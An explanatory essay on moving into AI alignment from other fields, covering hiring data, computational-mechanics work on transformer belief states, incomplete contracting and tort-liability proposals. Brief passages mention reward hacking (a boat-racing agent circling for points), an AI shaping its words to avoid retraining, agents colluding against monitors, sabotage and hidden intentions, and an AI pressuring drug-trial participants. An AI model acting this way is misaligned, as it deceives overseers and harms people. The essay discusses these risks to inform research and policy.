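Research funding, however, gives TJ some support. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, a grant programme whose partners include AI companies and foundations. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists economics and cognitive science among the successful fields, alongside mathematics. Professors who win these grants can work on alignment from their own departments, so they never appear in a count of vacancies. But 60 grants spread over many subjects don't amount to a career path, and most applications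 failed.

Gates's alternatives to research have also become harder to judge. 80,000 Hours still recommends them. In *AI safety needs more than engineers*, Avital, a writer and researcher who went to graduate school for medieval history, says that writing, managing people and dealing with bureaucracies are useful, and *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls operations and management neglected. But the shortage is mostly of experienced people. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* lists chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and programme managers among the posts that growing organisations struggle to fill, and a psychologist who has just finished a doctorate can't apply for most of these.

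The job market is hardest for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that, at eight AI safety organisations, only 6 per cent of advertised jobs were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the hiring evidence. The review projects that these programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows this year, while the senior researchers who could supervise them remain scarce.

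In recent interviews, many experienced people who tried to move into AI safety from other fields described a frustrating reception. They had 15 years of professional experience on average, and some had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. One went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Several people involved in hiring said they screened for shared values by asking which events and programmes a candidate had attended, and newcomers can hardly do well on such questions. A former public health official had heard more than once that government employees were too rigid for AI safety work.

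Employers have reasons for caution. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that some candidates with impressive CVs did badly in trial work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also makes a fair case that people who run programmes or recruit for the field need to know it well, while accountants and company lawyers do not. Still, asking which events someone has attended is a poor way to find out what they know, and some of the "retraining" newcomers do consists of becoming known to people in the field.

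### When AI does the research

Gates wrote before AI could do much research, when the usual advice to a neuroscientist was to learn to program and run machine-learning experiments. That advice is less obviously right at the end of 2026.

Coding is less of an obstacle than it was, as Ryan Kidd of MATS discussed in January 2026 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Organisations have mostly wanted what MATS calls "iterators", people who develop an idea through one experiment after another. That is beginning to change, partly because coding agents make the engineering easier. A psychologist with a good idea for an experiment on language models may no longer need an engineer to run it.

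But the same tools may make the psychologist's labour less valuable. MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that automation was raising the standard expected of human researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that recent progress in AI has shifted demand towards senior people, and predicts that the need for junior ones will keep falling.

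This evidence is about junior researchers in general, so applying it to people from other fields is an inference. A year spent becoming a junior machine-learning experimenter is probably worth less than it was in 2022, because coding agents can now do more of that work. Knowledge from another field could become more valuable if it helps someone think of questions that the agents wouldn't generate, but there is little evidence yet that it does.

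Judging the results may remain human work for longer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a later stage at which AI systems do most of the research while people evaluate it and allocate resources, much like a funding body. But many alignment questions have no clear test, and human judgement about the answers can be systematically wrong. An overoptimistic safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

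This is close to the problem Irving and Askell started from, with AI researchers in place of AI debaters. Psychologists who study how people misjudge arguments could therefore be more useful than they were in 2022. They would still need to understand machine learning, but more to judge papers than to write code.

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is scientific. Ammann expects brains, markets and trained networks to share principles, while Gates doubts that knowledge of the brain helps much with deep learning. Interpretability researchers have successfully borrowed from neuroscience, but this doesn't settle the question, because a technique for recording neurons could work on an artificial network even if brains and networks compute in different ways. It would be stronger evidence of shared principles if a theory of the brain correctly predicted something about a trained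 network that machine-learning researchers didn't expect.

They also disagree about how much weight to give vacancies, partly because they are advising different people. Someone who needs a salary next year should take Gates's count of jobs seriously, but a funder shouldn't, because funders help decide which jobs exist.

Gates would recruit mainly mathematicians and theorists, but would change that view if more of the best alignment researchers had come from the social sciences. PIBBSS recruits more widely, partly because if the field takes only mathematicians, nobody will find out what the others could have done. But with so few places available, wide recruitment also means that many more people spend months preparing for jobs they won't get. That drawback is hard to weigh because nobody seems to have counted how often economists or neuroscientists who make a serious attempt end up doing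 good alignment research, compared with mathematicians who do the same.

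## What has carried over from physics, neuroscience, economics and law

Without such a count, the best evidence comes from individual pieces of work that apply another field's ideas to alignment. People rarely publish failed attempts, so these cases can show how knowledge transfers but not how often it does.

### Physics

The best example from physics is a project that PIBBSS supported. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a theory called computational mechanics to predict the structure of a small language model's internal activations, and then found that structure in the model.

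Computational mechanics began as a way to study chaotic systems. It describes what an observer has to keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. One of the paper's examples is a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. The machine has three hidden states, one for each step. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which step comes next, so each gets a probability of one third. If the first digit they read is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random digit, because the random step prints a 1 only half the time. The reader should then assign a probability of two thirds to a random digit coming next and one third to the fixed 0.

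The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. The reader's probabilities form a row η, and the table T(x) gives the chances that the machine prints x while moving from each state to each next state. After seeing x, the reader's new row is ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries, so that the probabilities add up to one.

These beliefs contain more than a forecast of the next digit. A reader who has seen 01 knows that the random digit comes next, while one who has seen 10 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 does. Both readers give even odds on the next digit, but if it is a 0, the first knows that another 0 will follow and the second knows that a 1 will. So even a network trained only to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or, here, a digit) can predict later tokens better by keeping the two beliefs apart.

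A process called Mess3 has three hidden states and prints one of three letters at each step. A reader's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points for all the beliefs a reader could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A network is unlikely to contain this fractal by accident, so looking for it is a good test of whether the network represents these beliefs.

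Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on sequences from Mess3 without showing it the hidden states. They fed it every possible input and recorded its activations, 64 numbers at each position. They then used linear regression to find the plane in this 64-dimensional space that best matched the correct beliefs, and on that plane the activations formed the fractal.

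The shape emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent, and when the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. Both results make it unlikely that the regression simply imposed the shape. In a separate process with 36 possible beliefs, many of them with identical next-token forecasts, distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much more closely than distances between forecasts (0.31).

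This work drew much from knowledge of the old field. Paul Riechers, the senior author, is a theoretical physicist with a doctorate from the group that developed computational mechanics. Adam Shai was an experimental neuroscientist who had come across the theory years earlier but never found a use for it. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), both recalled thinking at first that it wouldn't apply to transformers, which lack the internal loops that brains have. Riechers had to learn how transformers work, first from Shai and later at MATS, and Shai said he still lacked the mathematics to follow all of the theory. It seems doubtful that either could have done the work alone.

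A theory from outside machine learning correctly predicted something surprising about a trained network. This supports Ammann's bet that some principles hold whatever a system is made of, although the theory is about prediction in general rather than brains.

In 2024 the evidence covered only toy networks and processes with three to five hidden states, and nobody had tested how the network updated its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) worked out how attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, alters the ideal pattern. In the strongest follow-up, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six ordinary open-source language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly invented. They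 could read the correct beliefs from the activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the belief in a model's activations with an unrelated one, its predictions became much worse, which suggests that the models use these beliefs.

But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well, and strings of Fs, Qs and Vs are very different from English. Shai and colleagues expect real text to involve far more hidden states than a model has room to represent. The model would have to compress them somehow, and researchers could no longer calculate the right answer to compare with the model's. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents, but again in processes that the researchers specify themselves, and nobody can yet use the approach to tell whether a chatbot is lying.

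Simplex, which Shai and Riechers founded, has advertised for a research scientist, preferably with a doctorate in physics, neuroscience or a comparable field, and with extensive machine-learning experience.

### Neuroscience

Neuroscience, Shai's field, contributed less to this project than one might expect. When ChatGPT came out, Shai was training rats and studying their visual cortex, and believed that intelligent behaviour must depend on details such as loops between neurons and the complicated branches that receive their signals. Transformers have neither, so in this case Shai's knowledge of the brain was misleading.

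Experience with experiments was more useful. A neuroscientist who wants to study abstraction looks for the simplest task involving it that a rat can learn, then records the rat's brain during the task. Shai proposed a similar experiment in which a transformer is trained on two processes with the same hidden structure, one producing As and Bs and the other Xs and Ys, and then tested on sequences that mix the two alphabets. If the network has learned the common structure, it should predict these sequences well, and its internal patterns of beliefs about the two processes should line up.

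The analysis is also familiar from neuroscience. Researchers who record many neurons at once often use linear regression to estimate something from the whole population's activity, such as the direction an animal is about to move. Shai and colleagues did much the same with a network's activations. The method works better on a network than on a brain because researchers can record every unit and change its activity at will. As Shai put it in Mahalingam's *Understanding intelligence* (2025), a neuroscientist no longer has to choose between studying humans, whose brains are hard to access, and rats, whose brains are easier to access but whose behaviour is simpler.

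Linear regression isn't specific to neuroscience, since many machine-learning researchers use it too. The difficult part was knowing what to look for, and that came from physics. The 2023 PIBBSS fellow similarly found that neuroscience methods don't carry over one-to-one. One likely reason is that many of those methods exist to cope with noisy recordings from a small sample of cells, which isn't a problem with artificial networks.

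Matthew Clarke came to interpretability from biomedical research and worked with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activations into many separate parts, or "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Clarke found that a few combinations of features are very common and most are rare, so someone who interprets each feature separately could miss what the common combinations represent. Practice in finding structure in large, messy datasets probably helped Clarke more than any particular fact about cells or diseases, none of which seems to have been necessary. People from many sciences have that practice.

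Steve Byrnes relies much more heavily on facts about the brain. Byrnes distinguishes a learning system from a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing. The steering system, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger. Engineers who copied only the learning system would still have to decide what drives to give it. Byrnes therefore wants to know how the human steering system produces social instincts like compassion, in case something similar could make an AI care about people.

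This work uses neuroscience, but Byrnes trained as a physicist and learned the neuroscience later, so his case is weak evidence of how easily neuroscientists can move into alignment. Its usefulness also depends on whether advanced AI will resemble the brain. The leading systems at the end of 2026 grew out of language models, not from attempts to copy the brain, so that resemblance looks less likely than it did a few years ago, though a later generation of AI could change that.

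### Economics

For decades, economists have studied a version of the alignment problem called the principal-agent problem, in which the agent may not want what the principal wants. The ideal solution would be a complete contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, applies the idea of incomplete contracts to AI.

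One of their examples is a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour during training, have similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to go round in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

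Economists regard incomplete contracts as normal, because people can't foresee everything, can't describe everything they foresee, and can't always check afterwards what happened. They therefore look for the best incomplete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend the same attitude to rewards, which would make the boat an example of a normal problem rather than a silly mistake. They also compare contracts that both sides expect to renegotiate with rewards that designers expect to revise. Designers then have to decide how much risk to accept by releasing a system before better information arrives.

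One obvious weakness of the analogy is that an employee has personal interests before signing anything, whereas an AI system gets its goals from its designers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that once the stated reward differs from what people want, a system that pursues it will behave as if it had competing interests. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that the economists' remedies will work. In some cases, a principal can solve the problem by selling the whole project to the agent, who then keeps all the returns and so has a strong incentive to run it well. This requires an agent who has money and wants more of it. Doing the equivalent with a misaligned AI would mean giving it control of the project, which is what alignment researchers are trying to avoid.

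Economists learned from legal scholars that contracts between people work partly because law and culture fill the gaps, so that both sides understand what the contract implies but doesn't state. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put most of their hopes in AI systems that can fill gaps the same way. Seven years later, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still describes what incomplete contracting means for language models as underexplored, and the theory's vocabulary has carried over more than its results.

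UK AISI has already funded work in economics through the Alignment Project, which offers researchers up to £1 million. In the first round, UK AISI awarded more than £27 million to winners it chose from a shortlist of 101.

UK AISI's questions for economists are useful because they show where standard models stop working. According to one well-known result, an employer who doesn't know everything an employee could do is safest with a simple contract that pays a fixed share of output, as long as the employee can't do anything catastrophic, such as sabotage. Sabotage is one of the main worries with advanced AI, so an open question is which contract is best when it is possible. Economic models of persuasion also treat the speaker's aims as fixed, but training can change an AI's aims in response to what it says, and an AI that knows this might choose its words to avoid being changed. AI agents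 may also be able to show each other parts of their code, which would make their promises more credible than human ones and could make it easier for them to collude against the people monitoring them.

An economic theorist already knows most of the mathematics for these problems but has to learn how AI models are trained, in enough detail to see which assumptions fail.

### Law

Gabriel Weil's tort-law proposal is the clearest example of work that drew mainly on knowledge from an earlier field. Weil taught tort law, which covers most lawsuits between private parties other than contract disputes, and had worked mainly on climate policy. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil recalls knowing about AI risk for more than a decade but considering it a problem for technical people. At PIBBSS in 2023, the AI researcher Alan Chan mentored Weil and helped with the technical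 side. Weil told Touro Law that non-lawyers were already discussing liability for AI but ignoring existing tort doctrine, and that joining the discussion was "pretty easy" after learning what the risks were.

Under current US law, someone harmed by an AI system would usually have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. That is hard when nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and not building the system doesn't count as a precaution. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. American courts already apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

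Strict liability still leaves out the largest risks. A company that caused a $10 trillion disaster would go bankrupt after paying a tiny part of the damages, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil proposes that courts charge companies for these risks when a smaller accident reveals them, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks or pressures people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If the court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives an extra $20 million.

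Punitive damages also have to account for the chance that the smaller accident never happens. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an uninsurable loss of $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. If the court would award $10 million in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected damages before deployment are only $100,000, far too little to make it take the risk seriously. The award would have to be $1 billion for the expected damages to equal the expected loss.

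It isn't entirely clear which award Weil has in mind. The drug-trial example follows the smaller one, since the punitive damages add up to the expected loss with no correction for the chance of escaping a lawsuit. Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

Here S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, N is the expected uninsurable harm, CP is that plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all compensable injuries.

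Suppose the accident does $50 million of damage to a single plaintiff, and EP equals EA. If CT means the harm expected before deployment, it is 1 per cent of $50 million, or $500,000. CP divided by CT is then 100, and the award is $1 billion. But Weil also writes that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system has actually done, which would make CT $50 million and the award $10 million. Weil's stated goal is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, and only the $1 billion award achieves this.

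The same arithmetic helps explain the main objection, that there may be too few smaller accidents. If their probability were 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $100 billion, but Weil understands that insurance policies currently stop at around $10 billion. An AI capable enough to hide its intentions might also cause no revealing accidents before a catastrophe.

Weil replies that the accidents don't have to happen, as long as companies think they might. Legislatures could also require developers to buy liability insurance before they deploy a system, so that a cautious insurer has to approve the risk. This is a good answer to the problem of developers underestimating the danger, but it doesn't help much if the accidents really are rare, because the insurer would have little reason to charge for them either. Weil accepts that other policies might then be necessary.

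This change also faces legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In the drug-trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times larger. Weil expects legislatures would probably have to make the change.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could estimate such risks consistently, and suspects that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Trout would have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on estimates from a survey of experts. A scoring method from economics would reward honest answers, and the fees could pay for safety research. Weil objects to taxes on AI risk in general because it is very hard to know how dangerous a system is before it fails, whereas a jury at least knows how it failed.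 That objection also applies to Trout's fee. Both schemes need an estimate of a small probability of disaster, which lawyers can't supply, and Weil has asked technical researchers to work on it.

An economic model by Chen supports part of Weil's case. Making companies pay more in damages than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents can leave society better off. But when companies can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability alone can't produce the best outcome, and regulation may do better.

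Other legal scholars have since applied familiar doctrines to AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) sorts the harms that AI agents cause partly by comparing the agents with independent contractors and professional advisers, whose mistakes existing law already covers. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make leading AI companies pay part of the cost of each other's catastrophic failures, which would give them a reason to share safety techniques with rivals. It would also spread the cost across more companies, although even together they couldn't pay for the worst disasters.
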